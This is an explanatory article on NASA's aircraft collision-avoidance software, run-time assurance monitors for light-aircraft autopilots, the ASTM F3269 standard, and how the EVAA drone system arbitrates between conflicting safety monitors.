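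NASA then tried the software on a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine light aeroplane whose avionics sent flight data wirelessly to a mobile device. According to NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the drone and Cirrus tests were meant to show that an app could prevent ground collisions, to measure how each aircraft flew the escape manoeuvres, and to assess protection and nuisance activations. The patent describes the flight evaluations as "limited" and the results as promising, but gives no figures. Independent researchers measured the software's performance from 2022 onwards.

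A reporter for Plane & Pilot tried the phone version in a simulator with Cirrus avionics. Flying at night, the reporter saw three green arrows, one for each escape. The right arrow turned yellow and then became a red cross, and the straight arrow soon did the same. The phone then directed the reporter through a climbing left turn at 30 degrees of bank, which cleared the ridge. In daylight without the software, the reporter tried to climb straight ahead and stalled, unaware that there was a way out around a corner to the left.

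The demonstration used one pilot in a chosen scenario, but it shows how the software can find an escape that a person cannot see. This version only gave guidance, so it had to warn early enough for a pilot to react. Skoog told the magazine that even a warning-only system improves accident rates by about 50 percent, though the article gives no data for that figure. NASA (2015) invited pilots at that July's AirVenture air show to evaluate a test version of the app.

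Skoog and colleagues applied for the patent in December 2014 and received it in April 2017. The patent also describes a way to combine iGCAS with a traffic system, which avoids other aircraft. The traffic system sends its possible escape maneuvers to iGCAS, which checks whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground at the end of each one. The traffic system then ignores any that fail.

When no escape maneuver avoids both dangers, terrain avoidance always takes priority. This is in effect the fixed ranking that EVAA's designers later replaced with a comparison of consequences.

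### What EVAA inherited

iGCAS already had the modular design that Skoog later applied to EVAA as a whole. Separate modules sense the aircraft's state, store the terrain, predict the escapes, scan the ground and determine when to act, exchanging data through a common interface. Engineers can replace the map module without rewriting the prediction of a turn.

The team also made this sequence a common structure for different hazards. Skoog's diagram has the same steps for terrain, other aircraft, weather and missiles: sense the threat, predict where it will be, predict the escapes, and decide whether to evade. A developer writing a new monitor can therefore start with a known design. The structure suits an engine failure less well than dangers an aircraft can fly away from, because after an engine failure the aircraft needs somewhere to land.

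The coupler also comes from this work. After iGCAS selects an escape, the coupler converts the predicted climb and turn into settings that the installed autopilot already accepts, such as a climb rate and a bank angle. If the aircraft has an automatic throttle, the coupler selects full power. An autopilot without a bank setting can follow a heading, a rate of turn or a waypoint instead.

The coupler cannot make a slow autopilot respond faster, however. If the autopilot takes three seconds to roll into a turn and the configuration file allows for one, a 60-knot drone will start turning about 200 feet late. In the ridge example, that is twice the allowance for position error and wingspan. Engineers who fit iGCAS to a new aircraft therefore have to measure how its autopilot flies each escape.

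## Certifying the monitor instead of the autopilot, 2013 to 2021

iGCAS needs an autopilot to fly its escapes, and most small aeroplanes do not have one. In the mid-2010s a simple two-axis autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, sometimes more than the aeroplane was worth. Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft Autopilots*, blame certification for much of the problem. A faulty autopilot can crash an aircraft, so its developer has to meet the strictest software requirements. They cite an estimate that this checking takes up to half of an avionics software budget.

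The lack of autopilots probably caused deaths. Loss of control causes more than 40 percent of fatal accidents in general aviation, which includes most private flying. A joint committee of the FAA and industry estimated that autopilots would halve such accidents at night and in cloud.

In 2013 the US Congress passed the Small Aircraft Revitalization Act, which called for performance requirements in place of detailed design rules for small aeroplanes. The FAA began working with NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the University of Tulsa to find a cheaper way to approve autopilots. Engineers from all four organisations set out their argument in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016).

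### A cheap autopilot inside a certified system

The proposal was to certify the autopilot to a lower level and surround it with a monitor, a switch and a fallback that meet the level required for the whole system. If a failure could kill people, the required level is Level A, the highest in civil aviation. The evidence for the combination could be strong enough for that risk even though the evidence for the autopilot alone would not be. The approach saves money only if the monitor and fallback are much simpler than the autopilot.

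Nagarajan and colleagues trace the design to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a more capable one. The four partners applied the idea to the approval of light-aircraft autopilots.

One objection is that nobody would have tested the autopilot exhaustively. Hook and colleagues reply that certified software isn't tested exhaustively either, and that developers instead put it through checks that raise confidence in it. They are right, but this is also true of the monitor, so its Level A certificate would not rule out a mistake.

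The S-TEC 55X, a certified autopilot in a Cessna R182 test aeroplane, supports the argument better. The aeroplane belonged to Adaptive Aerospace Group, a company that studied the idea for Skoog and Hook. The autopilot does not measure airspeed, so if the pilot selects a climb that the engine can't sustain, it holds the climb and may stall the aeroplane. In that situation the autopilot works as certified but is still dangerous, and a simple airspeed monitor could catch the problem.

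The partners did not want the autopilot to be a complete black box. They drew on a project that the Air Force Research Laboratory began with the company Barron Associates in 2013. The project's engineers concluded that the case for approval is stronger with some evidence that the autopilot works under stated conditions, such as when it receives reliable navigation data.

### Four claims and three conditions

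An assurance case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. Skoog and Hook sketch one for a light aircraft whose pilot is the fallback:

1. The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight. The evidence is the pilot's training and licence.
2. Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time.
3. The autopilot does not operate in an unsafe part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which the aircraft can fly. The monitor prevents the pilot from engaging it there and disengages it if the aircraft enters.
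4. The autopilot cannot cause a loss of control, because the monitor disengages it early enough for the pilot to recover.

They offer this as an example and leave the complete case to later work. They say the approach needs independent and partitioned monitors, an architecture that allows switching, and a safe "plan b".

A rough calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose a cheap autopilot steers towards danger once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and fallback fail in one of every 100,000 such cases. If the failures are independent, the system fails once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that one autopilot failure in 1,000 comes from a bad sensor that also misleads the monitor. The system then fails about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often, even though the monitor's software is no worse.

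The wiring can also undermine the monitor's independence from the autopilot. Adaptive Aerospace Group proposed a relay that would close the same circuit as the pilot's disconnect button. With this design, the monitor could disconnect the uncertified autopilot only if the autopilot responded correctly to the signal. Cutting the autopilot's power would avoid this dependence, but the pilot would need longer to re-engage it. The company said that only the FAA could decide whether the simpler relay was certifiable.

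### The OLIV drone

The partners called their design the outer loop integrity verifier (OLIV). The outer loop is the part of an autopilot that follows a course or altitude, while the inner loop keeps the aircraft steady.

NASA first tried OLIV at Armstrong on a small drone. The team deliberately gave the autopilot an unreliable source of position data. The source failed, as the team expected, and without the monitor the autopilot would have sent the drone out of control. The monitor compared each position with the one before it. If the change exceeded a preset limit, the monitor treated the data as probably invalid and immediately gave control to a human pilot.

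This check is simple because an aircraft's position cannot change abruptly. A drone flying at 20 metres a second with ten position updates a second should move about two metres between updates. A five-metre limit on that movement would catch a sudden 50-metre error but miss an error that grew by one metre a second, because each update would add only a tenth of a metre. After a minute, the drone would be 60 metres from the autopilot's estimate of its position. Catching slow drift requires a second source of information, such as another sensor.

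Skoog and Hook call the tests limited but successful. They don't report how many failures the monitor caught or missed, so the flights show that the handover worked but not how reliably.

The most useful finding was that it was sometimes unclear who was flying, because the monitor tripped several times in each flight and the handovers became routine. The Air Force had seen something similar with Auto GCAS. Some F-16 pilots believed they had flown a recovery themselves, until the recorded data showed that the system had started it slightly earlier. This mistake did little harm because the system was already recovering the aircraft, but a drone pilot who thought the autopilot was still flying would do nothing, leaving the drone with no fallback.

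The team also tried delaying the alert to the pilot. It concluded that the system needed to give a prompt and aggressive warning whenever it transferred control.

Even with a clear warning, the pilot may not be able to take over safely. OLIV relies on the pilot as the trusted fallback, whereas Auto GCAS treats the pilot as the untrusted controller. A pilot who suddenly receives control is most likely to be disoriented at night and in cloud, which is also when an autopilot is most valuable. Skoog and Hook recognise this difficulty and suggest alternatives such as a parachute. An example that Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed to ASTM's 2021 standard offers another option, which is to put a certified automatic recovery between a learning autopilot and the pilot.

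### How early the monitor must switch

The fourth claim in the assurance case depends on timing. The University of Tulsa worked out the timing for an imaginary aircraft that can only roll. Its bank angle is φ, its roll rate is *p*, and its motion follows

d*φ*/d*t* = *p*,  d*p*/d*t* = *u* − 2*p*.

Here *u* is the effect of the controls, up to 90 degrees per second squared in either direction. The −2 is roll damping, the air's resistance to a rolling wing. The aircraft must never bank beyond 90 degrees.

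Suppose it is rolling towards that limit at 60 degrees a second when the monitor disconnects the autopilot. If nobody touches the controls, *u* is zero and the roll rate decays as *p*₀e^(−2*t*), where *p*₀ is the rate at the switch. The aircraft rolls another *p*₀/2, or 30 degrees, so the monitor has to switch by 60 degrees of bank.

A pilot who instantly applies full opposite control makes *u* equal to −90. The roll rate is then

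*p*(*t*) = (*p*₀ + 45)e^(−2*t*) − 45,

which reaches zero at *t* = ½ ln(1 + *p*₀/45), or 0.42 seconds. Integrating the rate up to that moment gives the extra bank:

Δ*φ* = *p*₀/2 − 22.5 ln(1 + *p*₀/45).

At 60 degrees a second this is 30 − 19.1, or 10.9 degrees, so the monitor can wait until 79.1 degrees.

If the pilot takes half a second to react and the controls are neutral during that time, the roll rate falls to 60e^(−1), or 22.1 degrees a second, and the bank increases by half the difference between the two rates, or 19.0 degrees. The formula for full opposite control, with a starting rate of 22.1, gives another 2.1 degrees. The total is 21.0 degrees, so the monitor has to switch by the time the bank reaches 69.0 degrees.

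The same calculation gives the latest safe bank angle at other roll rates:

| Roll rate at the switch | No recovery | Recovery after 0.5 s | Immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°/s | 75.0° | 79.9° | 86.5° |
| 60°/s | 60.0° | 69.0° | 79.1° |
| 90°/s | 45.0° | 57.4° | 69.7° |

The pilot's reaction time matters a great deal in this model. At 60 degrees a second, if the pilot takes two seconds to respond, the monitor can wait only until 60.5 degrees, barely further than if the pilot never responded. The confusion in the drone tests could easily delay a pilot by two seconds.

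The "no recovery" column assumes that the controls return to neutral as soon as the autopilot disconnects, so it is not the worst case. If a fault held them fully over for the half-second before the pilot acted, the aircraft would roll another 35.6 degrees, and the monitor would have to switch by 54.4 degrees. Choosing the 60-degree boundary to be cautious would not protect the aircraft against that fault.

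The 90-degree limit is also too generous for a real aeroplane, and Skoog and Hook call it somewhat arbitrary. In the no-recovery case, the model counts an aircraft that settles just short of 90 degrees as safe, but its wings would no longer hold it up, so its nose would drop and its speed would rise. Skoog and Hook acknowledge that roll interacts with these motions and that including them will probably rule out an exact formula. Engineers would then have to search for the boundary numerically, and someone would have to check that the search had missed nothing.

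### From the equation to a Cessna

Adaptive Aerospace Group proposed much tighter limits for its R182. The monitor would disconnect the autopilot at 30 degrees of bank, or with the nose 15 degrees above or 5 degrees below the horizon. It would also disconnect it if the aeroplane was on course to break a speed limit within five seconds. The company wanted the aeroplane to still be easy to fly when the pilot took over, because the autopilot might disconnect with little or no warning.

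Even these cautious limits can trip the monitor when the autopilot is flying correctly. The proposed minimum speed with the flaps up was 80 knots, 20 knots above the stall. The company noted that this is faster than the aeroplane's best gliding speed. After an engine failure, an autopilot that slowed to the best glide would trip the monitor, which would hand the aeroplane to a pilot already dealing with the failure. The designer has to add an exception for this case, and each exception makes the monitor more complex.

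Light aircraft also rarely report their flap position, which changes the safe speeds. The company therefore recommended two versions of the monitor's logic, one for aircraft that report it and one for those that do not.

The partners planned to test OLIV on larger drones and light aircraft in late 2015 and 2016, but Skoog and Hook's 2019 report gives results only from the small drone. They write that a regulator would still need a full model of pilot reactions, a way to certify the monitor and switch, and a large amount of flight and simulator data.

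NASA and the FAA also commissioned an industry study, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), which applied the approach to the flight and engine controls of a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) write in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that it is difficult to assess properly how well run-time monitoring and similar measures work.

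### The first industry standard

While the partners worked on light aircraft, a committee at the standards body ASTM wrote a general version of the design for drones. ASTM approved the first edition, F3269-17, on 1 September 2017. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the goal was for the FAA to accept a monitor built to the standard as sufficient protection, so that a manufacturer could keep changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft.

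EVAA and the standard developed together. NASA slides place the "1st Industry Standard" in a line of research that starts with the F-16's collision avoidance systems, and the first edition uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example. EVAA had begun flying with several monitors less than four months before ASTM approved that edition, so the team's earlier experience probably shaped it more than the results of those flights did. EVAA's influence on the second edition is easier to trace. Nagarajan and colleagues report that EVAA's first phase prompted discussion of modular design, recertification after software changes and conflicts between monitors, and that later work on EVAA influenced the new requirements for several monitors.

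The first edition divides the time a recovery takes into four parts: processing the sensor data, reaching a decision, starting the manoeuvre and completing it. A designer has to set the trigger threshold early enough to cover all four. The roll example leaves out the first two. At 60 degrees a second, the aircraft rolls about six degrees further for each tenth of a second that the sensors and monitor need, so a system that takes 0.2 seconds to decide would have to trigger at about 57 degrees instead of 69.

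ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) also treats repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. The deliberately unreliable position source on the OLIV drone would have failed that test.

### What changed in 2021

ASTM approved the second edition, F3269-21, on 15 July 2021. It has 21 pages, up from nine in the first edition. It still concentrates on drones, but designers may now apply it to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It also allows a human fallback, so it can describe OLIV as well as Auto GCAS.

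The definition of a complex function also changed. ASTM's comparison of the two editions shows that the 2017 text defined it as software whose behaviour is difficult to predict. The 2021 text defines it by a lack of assurance, so a car part can qualify even if its behaviour is completely predictable.

The new edition requires an input manager, a trusted component that checks data before the monitor uses it. The manager first rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It then tests whether the remaining values agree with each other and with known models of behaviour. This test could catch the slow drift that a frame-to-frame check misses, provided at least one of the compared sources is still correct.

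Designers also have to calculate coverage, the set of conditions in which the system can keep the aircraft safe. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the conditions in which each recovery works, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble, the coverage is

*D* = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

At least one monitor and at least one recovery have to work under every set of conditions the designer lists. If the calculation shows a gap, the designer has to add another monitor or recovery to fill it, or keep the aircraft out of those conditions. The calculation covers only the listed conditions, so a hazard that nobody thought of does not appear as a gap.

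ASTM's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026, as did GlobalSpec's in June. An active standard does not amount to FAA approval, and a manufacturer still has to persuade the regulator that its design is safe. According to the 2021 text, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

### Several monitors under the standard

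The 2017 edition contains little about conflicts. It assumes one safety monitor that may choose among several recoveries, and recommends that designers rank the recoveries by the state of the aircraft, the likely outcomes and the time each one needs.

The 2021 edition makes part of this advice mandatory. A system with several recoveries must have a priority scheme and be able to switch from one recovery to another. The arbitrator must evaluate every monitor's recommendation before it selects a recovery. The edition suggests choosing the recovery with the lowest-risk outcome but does not explain how to measure risk. Designers are free to choose the method, which also leaves room for departures such as the second switch in EVAA's later design.

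In Skoog's example of the aircraft between rocks and traffic, the result of the coverage formula depends on which recoveries count. If a recovery counts only when it keeps the whole aircraft safe, neither turn counts, because each ends in a collision. The situation then lies outside the coverage, and the designer is supposed to keep the aircraft from entering it. If the designer checks each recovery only against its own hazard, both turns count and the formula shows no gap, even though neither turn is safe.

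The standard's wording favours the stricter reading because it defines a recovery's coverage by the safety of the larger system. On that reading, in every condition inside the coverage, at least one recovery is safe and the arbitrator must find it. The arbitrator would choose the less harmful of two collisions only outside the coverage, where the standard does not assure safety.

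## The first EVAA flights with several monitors, 2015 to 2017

Skoog's team at Armstrong was preparing a drone with three safety monitors while ASTM's committee was writing a standard based on a single monitor. The team's project, called Traveler, included the FAA and the Air Force Research Laboratory as partners. It produced the first version of EVAA in which two monitors could request control at the same time.

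*NASA’s Traveler To Demo ‘Trustworthy’ UAS Autonomy* (2016), Grams Luftfartsblogg's copy of an Aviation Week article, describes the rescue mission the team had in mind. A 911 call would send a drone to an injured person in the wilderness. The drone would get possible routes from Google Maps, use its safety functions to assess the risk of each, and file a flight request for an acceptable one. Once someone had loaded the medical supplies, it would fly to the victim, arranging a fuel stop on the way if necessary, and set up a link to medical staff after landing. Running the safety functions before take-off would rule out dangerous routes, so the functions should rarely have to intervene in the air.

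### Two goals, and how far the project got

Skoog set two goals for Traveler. The first was to fly an autonomous aircraft outside restricted airspace, which the military can close to other traffic. NASA would need the FAA's authorization, and a safety pilot would keep the drone in sight. The second goal was to fly part of a mission with no safety pilot and no radio link. The safety case for that flight would rest on "human equivalency", meaning evidence that the drone was as safe as one with a human pilot.

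Some people had told Skoog that the FAA would never allow this. According to Skoog, officials at FAA headquarters instead said they needed the data and asked what would help.

The team appears to have met neither goal. No such flight appears in NASA's slides from 2017 and 2018 or in Hook and Skoog's later history of the work. Skoog had planned the first demonstration for early 2017 and the second for early 2018, but flight tests of EVAA did not begin until May 2017.

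The first-phase drone also lacked equipment that the second goal required. Skoog's plan for the rescue flight called for traffic avoidance and obstacle-detecting sensors, but *Trustworthy Autonomy Development and Flight Demonstration* (Skoog, 2017) still listed traffic avoidance as a later addition. The test setup in the same slides included a safety pilot with a separate radio link, and another link for the test director.

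There is slightly more doubt about the first goal. The slides describe Coyote Flats, one of the project's test ranges about 150 miles north of Edwards, as already in use, but they do not state whether EVAA flew there or whether the airspace was restricted.

### Three monitors and one switch

The team used a waypoint follower as the untrusted controller, in place of the learning software that EVAA was meant to make safe. A waypoint follower steers an aircraft from one set of coordinates to the next, and most drone autopilots include one. It was a reasonable choice for testing the switch, because the monitors respond to where the aircraft is going, whatever is steering it. But it flies predictably, and learned software might put the drone into attitudes and speeds that these tests never reached.

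The ground collision monitor was iGCAS with a database of obstacles, such as towers, added to its terrain map. A geofence monitor kept the drone within approved airspace. The third monitor, a forced landing system, took over after a failure in flight and used a map of risks on the ground to find the safest place to land. If the drone could not reach a safe place, the system would look for the safest place to crash. Hook and Skoog compare this function to Captain Sullenberger's landing of an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009.

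All three monitors used stored data, so the drone could avoid a tower on its map but not a crane put up the day before.

Each monitor had its own recovery manoeuvre, and a switch controller chose which manoeuvre to send to the autopilot. Skoog's 2017 slides label this component the "Decider" in one diagram and the Moral Compass in another. It compared the consequences that the monitors reported. If no monitor needed control, the aircraft kept following its waypoints.

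An integrity monitor replaced ASTM's input manager. The version Hook and Skoog later described also checks the health of the system itself. Such checks matter more with several monitors. If a faulty position made the terrain monitor predict a crash, its false alarm could take control from a geofence monitor that was working correctly.

The monitors made their decisions separately but shared a map manager and a trajectory manager, so one map error could cause wrong decisions in more than one of them. The early version ran on a single small computer, with a processor like the one in a Samsung phone. Skoog said in 2016 that "it runs everything", including the route planner. This setup was good enough for research, but anyone certifying the design would have to show that a fault in the planner could not slow or stop the monitors.

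### Why NASA left the monitors unconnected

The team could have prevented many conflicts by connecting the monitors, as the iGCAS patent proposed for traffic and terrain. But engineers would then have had to connect the monitor for each new hazard to the existing monitors, and retest those monitors whenever the new one changed.

Traveler deliberately did without these connections. Skoog gives the research objective as evaluating how the monitors interact dynamically "with no integration between monitors".

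The word "dynamically" matters because one monitor's escape maneuver can create an emergency for another. Suppose a drone is flying at 35 knots towards a no-fly zone, with a tower off to its left. The way ahead is clear of obstacles, so the collision monitor does not act. At the last moment, the geofence monitor commands a left turn. At 40 degrees of bank, the turn has a radius of about 129 feet, and the drone turns 90 degrees in 3.4 seconds. Partway through the turn, the tower is in front of it. If the only remaining escape from the tower is a right turn, the collision monitor has to send the drone back towards the no-fly zone.

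Both monitors have worked correctly, and comparing their commands at the first turn would have shown no conflict. The switch has about three seconds to decide on the second turn, and any autopilot delay shortens that time. Once the drone clears the tower, the geofence monitor may trigger again, and control could then switch rapidly back and forth between the two trusted monitors.

Forced landing and terrain avoidance conflict for a more basic reason. A drone that has lost power has to descend to the ground, which the terrain monitor is meant to prevent. It also cannot fly the terrain monitor's climbing escapes without power. If the switch gave the terrain monitor control, the drone would lose speed trying to climb and might not reach its landing place. The switch has to let the forced landing continue, but the drone still needs terrain avoidance if there is a hill on the way.

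### From requirements to flight

The project used two aircraft. Engineers first developed the software on a quadcopter called QR4, and by March 2016 they had flown it with ground collision avoidance and an obstacle database. The main test aircraft was Elissa, a modified FireFLY6 commercial drone from BirdsEyeView Aerobotics. Elissa was a flying wing that weighed up to nine pounds, with a 60-inch span and pivoting rotors that let it take off vertically. Skoog's slides do not name the drone that flew in May 2017, but it was probably Elissa, which the team had chosen for the demonstrations.

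Skoog's slides give these dates for the main steps:

| Date | Work completed or begun |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | Functional requirements completed |
| January 2017 | Research processor installed |
| February 2017 | Design completed |
| March 2017 | Coding, hardware-in-the-loop simulation and aircraft characterization flights completed |
| May 2017 | Integrated verification completed and EVAA flight tests begun |

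In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the real flight computer controls a simulated aircraft, so engineers can look for errors in timing and switching without risking the drone. Characterization flights supply the measurements of the aircraft's responses that iGCAS needs. In May, the team also installed lights and a sound system so the drone could signal to people nearby what it was about to do.

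The team went from requirements to flight in six months, which is fast, though it already had a working terrain monitor. The ASTM committee had finished its draft standard in November 2016, and Skoog scheduled NASA's comments on gaps in the draft for June 2017.

NASA also built test ranges for low-altitude flights. The nearest covered 3.3 square miles just north of Armstrong's buildings. According to Grams Luftfartsblogg, the plan for the site included the old space shuttle hangar, a 140-foot tower, telephone poles and other obstacles, in what Skoog called "a fake little town". A second range on the Edwards base had modest changes in terrain, and Coyote Flats was at high altitude, with trees and steep ground.

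The ranges had instruments that did not depend on the drone's own sensors. A tracking unit weighing less than half a pound recorded the aircraft's position, and NASA expected it to be accurate to about a centimetre. A laser scanner mapped the ground and obstacles, and long-range cameras could follow the aircraft to within four inches at 2,000 feet. Skoog reported in June 2017 that the tracking unit and scanner were working. The team could have used these instruments to measure how close the drone came to an obstacle or a boundary without relying on the monitors' position data.

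### The no-fly zone and the 600-foot obstacle

In 2018 Skoog listed a conflict between monitors among the project's flight test accomplishments. The accompanying illustration has labels for a no-fly zone, a 600-foot obstacle and three functions that took control: waypoint following, the geofence and ground collision avoidance. The illustration comes without a written account of the run.

In the most likely sequence, which is close to the tower example, waypoint following flew the drone towards the no-fly zone, and the geofence monitor took control to turn it away. The turn brought the drone towards the obstacle, so the collision monitor requested a different course, and the switch gave that monitor control. The drone may instead have avoided the obstacle first and headed for the no-fly zone as a result. In either case, EVAA's design would return control to waypoint following once neither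 monitor needed it. The slide does not give the time of any handover.

It also leaves open whether the drone entered the no-fly zone. If it did, the switch allowed a boundary violation to avoid a crash, which would be a test of choosing the lesser harm. If the drone avoided both hazards, the flight was more like the Auto ICAS runs on the F-16, in which there was always a safe path. When there is no safe path, violating the boundary would be the sensible choice, since the drone would survive that but probably not a collision.

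The obstacle may have existed only in the collision monitor's database. It was more than four times as tall as the tower planned for the range near Armstrong, and the monitor used stored data, so engineers could have added an imaginary obstacle. That would have let them test the decision without losing the drone if it made a mistake. But the drone did not have to detect anything, so the run is no evidence that it could avoid an obstacle missing from its map.

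Hook, Skoog and colleagues presented the approach in *Initial considerations of a multi-layered run time assurance approach* at an IEEE aerospace conference in March 2018. NASA's slides on the flights do not report the number of runs, the closest distances to the obstacle or the boundary, or the number of failures or nuisance activations. They support only the conclusion that EVAA, in flight on a small drone, passed control between waypoint following and two separately working monitors whose outputs conflicted, and how reliably it did so is unknown.

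The test also covered only one of the three possible pairs of monitors. The slides describe no flight in which the forced landing system conflicted with terrain avoidance or the geofence. A conflict with the geofence could easily occur if a drone gliding down after a failure could avoid a dangerous landing site only by crossing a boundary.

Even for the pair that NASA did test, one successful run could not rule out a failure rate as high as 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The team would have needed 29 independent successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 10 percent, and that result would apply only to conflicts similar to the ones it flew.

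## How EVAA chooses between conflicting monitors

In 2017, EVAA passed control between the geofence and collision monitors by comparing the consequence of a boundary violation with that of a crash. Each monitor calculates consequence from a replaceable set of weights that NASA calls the rules of behaviour.

The Moral Compass's name may come from a dictionary definition of autonomy that Skoog quoted in *Trustworthy Autonomy* in 2016, "self-directing freedom and especially moral independence". The component has no such independence, because it only picks the highest consequence. Skoog put "morals" in air quotes when explaining it to Aviation Week.

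### The decision, step by step

Skoog's interview and NASA's diagrams of the software together give this sequence:

1. The integrity manager checks the sensor data and passes it to the monitors.
2. Each monitor predicts the threat and its own escapes, and works out whether it has to act. Skoog's 2016 diagram includes an estimate of "threat lethality" in this step.
3. A monitor that has to act applies the rules of behaviour to the predicted violation, which gives the consequence of being denied control.
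4. The monitor sends the Moral Compass that consequence and the type of manoeuvre it needs.
5. The Moral Compass selects the highest consequence.
6. The coupler turns the chosen manoeuvre into settings for the autopilot.

If *c*ᵢ is the consequence that monitor *i* reports, the monitor that gets control is

*i*\* = arg maxᵢ *c*ᵢ.

Skoog compared this to a driver's choice when a cat runs into the road. The driver weighs hitting the cat against swerving off a cliff and picks the action with less severe consequences.

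The rule minimises harm if whichever monitor gets control prevents its own accident and all the other accidents happen. If the reported consequences add up to *C*, and monitor *i* reports a consequence of *c*ᵢ, giving it control leaves a harm of *C* − *c*ᵢ, which is smallest when *c*ᵢ is largest.

The conditions do not always hold, because a recovery can come too late. If the terrain monitor reports a harm of 100 but can only reduce it to 90, while the traffic monitor reports 60 and can prevent its collision completely, the Moral Compass would choose the terrain monitor. That would leave a total harm of 150 (90 + 60), whereas choosing the traffic monitor would leave 100. To avoid this mistake, each monitor would have to report how much its control would reduce the harm, which is 10 for terrain and 60 for traffic. Skoog's description mentions only what happens if the monitor is denied control,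 so it is unclear whether EVAA's monitors calculate this reduction.

It is also unclear how much consequence depends on probability. NASA later wrote that the Moral Compass chooses the highest-priority task "based on weighing the odds of safety", and Skoog's slides call the method risk-based. Risk usually means probability multiplied by severity, so both descriptions suggest that the monitors account for how likely each accident is. Neither gives a formula, and the weight given to probability can change which accident the aircraft accepts.

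### How monitors rule out manoeuvres

If the chosen monitor has several escape manoeuvres, EVAA must also choose between them. In 2017 each monitor had its own recovery manoeuvre. In 2018 Skoog presented a diagram of the next version that adds a separate block for manoeuvre selection, with one input labelled "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence". Hook and Skoog kept this block in their later diagram.

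The label suggests that each monitor lists the manoeuvres it cannot accept, along with the consequence of flying each one. NASA's diagrams do not explain how the software combines the lists. One simple method would be to strike off the manoeuvre with the worst consequence, then the next worst, until only one is left. If *E*ᵢ(*m*) is the consequence that monitor *i* attaches to manoeuvre *m*, with zero meaning that the manoeuvre is acceptable, this method picks the *m* that minimises

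maxᵢ *E*ᵢ(*m*).

A manoeuvre that every monitor accepts scores zero, and EVAA always chooses it. If there isn't one, the aircraft flies the manoeuvre whose worst consequence is the least severe.

This would give EVAA much of the benefit of linking traffic and terrain avoidance, as the iGCAS patent does, without connecting the monitors to each other. A new monitor would only have to fill in the same kind of list. The monitors would still need a common set of manoeuvres, because the lists are useless if the terrain monitor's "climbing left turn" follows a different path from the traffic monitor's. EVAA's shared trajectory manager could supply those paths.

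### A tower or a piloted aircraft

According to NASA, EVAA puts human safety above property and property above the mission, and it may let a drone be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft. Skoog's 2018 slides apply the same order to a drone's collision monitors. They class an air collision as loss of life and a ground collision as loss of property. They class separation assurance, which keeps the drone a comfortable distance from other aircraft, as only behavioural.

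Suppose a piloted aircraft is closing on a drone from the left, and the drone can avoid it only by turning right, where there is a tower. We can weight a collision with the piloted aircraft at 1,000, hitting the tower and losing the drone at 30, and abandoning the mission at 1. These numbers are invented, and only their order comes from NASA.

The traffic monitor reports 1,000 and the obstacle monitor reports 30. The Moral Compass gives control to the traffic monitor, so the drone turns right and hits the tower.

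The decision depends on facts that the monitors may not have. If the approaching aircraft is another drone, the traffic monitor's consequence might be only 20, and the Moral Compass should favour avoiding the tower. If people are working on the tower, hitting it could kill as many people as hitting the aircraft. A radar return does not show whether a pilot is on board, nor does a tower's position and height in an obstacle database show whether anyone is on it. A cautious designer would set the traffic monitor to treat every unidentified aircraft as carrying people.

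The weights also have to change with the aircraft. On Skoog's slide, a ground collision counts as loss of property because nobody is on board the drone. In a Cirrus light aeroplane, the same collision would probably kill the pilot.

### A climbing left turn, and the same case without it

NASA published a simulator screenshot of a Cirrus SR22 flying among the Sierra Nevada mountains. The terrain display shows that the aeroplane can clear the ground by turning left, but not by turning right or flying straight ahead.

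If there is also another aircraft to the left at the same height, a level left turn would hit it, but a climbing left turn would pass above it. With two people in the Cirrus, one in the other aircraft, and an illustrative weight of 1,000 per life, a mid-air collision has a weight of 3,000 because it kills all three people.

| Manoeuvre | Terrain consequence | Traffic consequence | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
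| Right turn | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Straight ahead | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Level left turn | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Climbing left turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manoeuvre selection finds the climbing left turn, which avoids both accidents. A switch that let each monitor use only one fixed recovery might have missed it. If the terrain monitor's recovery were a level left turn and the traffic monitor's a right turn, the aircraft would crash whichever monitor had control.

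At high altitude, a light aeroplane may not have enough power to climb, which rules out the option in the fourth row. The traffic monitor then has the highest consequence, so the Cirrus flies into the mountain to avoid the other aircraft. The right turn and the straight path have the same score, so the software needs another way to choose between them.

Accounting for probability can reverse this decision. Without the turn, the aeroplane is certain to hit the mountain, but the other pilot may see the Cirrus and turn away. If the chance of a collision is 50 percent, the expected consequence of the level left turn is 1,500, which is less than the 2,000 for hitting the ground. The two options have equal expected consequences when the chance of a collision is two-thirds. Near that value, an error of a few percentage points in the estimate determines whether the aeroplane turns towards the traffic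 or flies into the mountain.

### Why monitors that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between the constraint set and the safe set. The constraint set contains every state in which the aircraft is currently within all its limits. The safe set contains only the states from which a particular controller can keep the aircraft within those limits from then on. In their example, a speeding car two feet from a wall is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is not in the safe set because it can't avoid doing so. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any achievable controller could provide.

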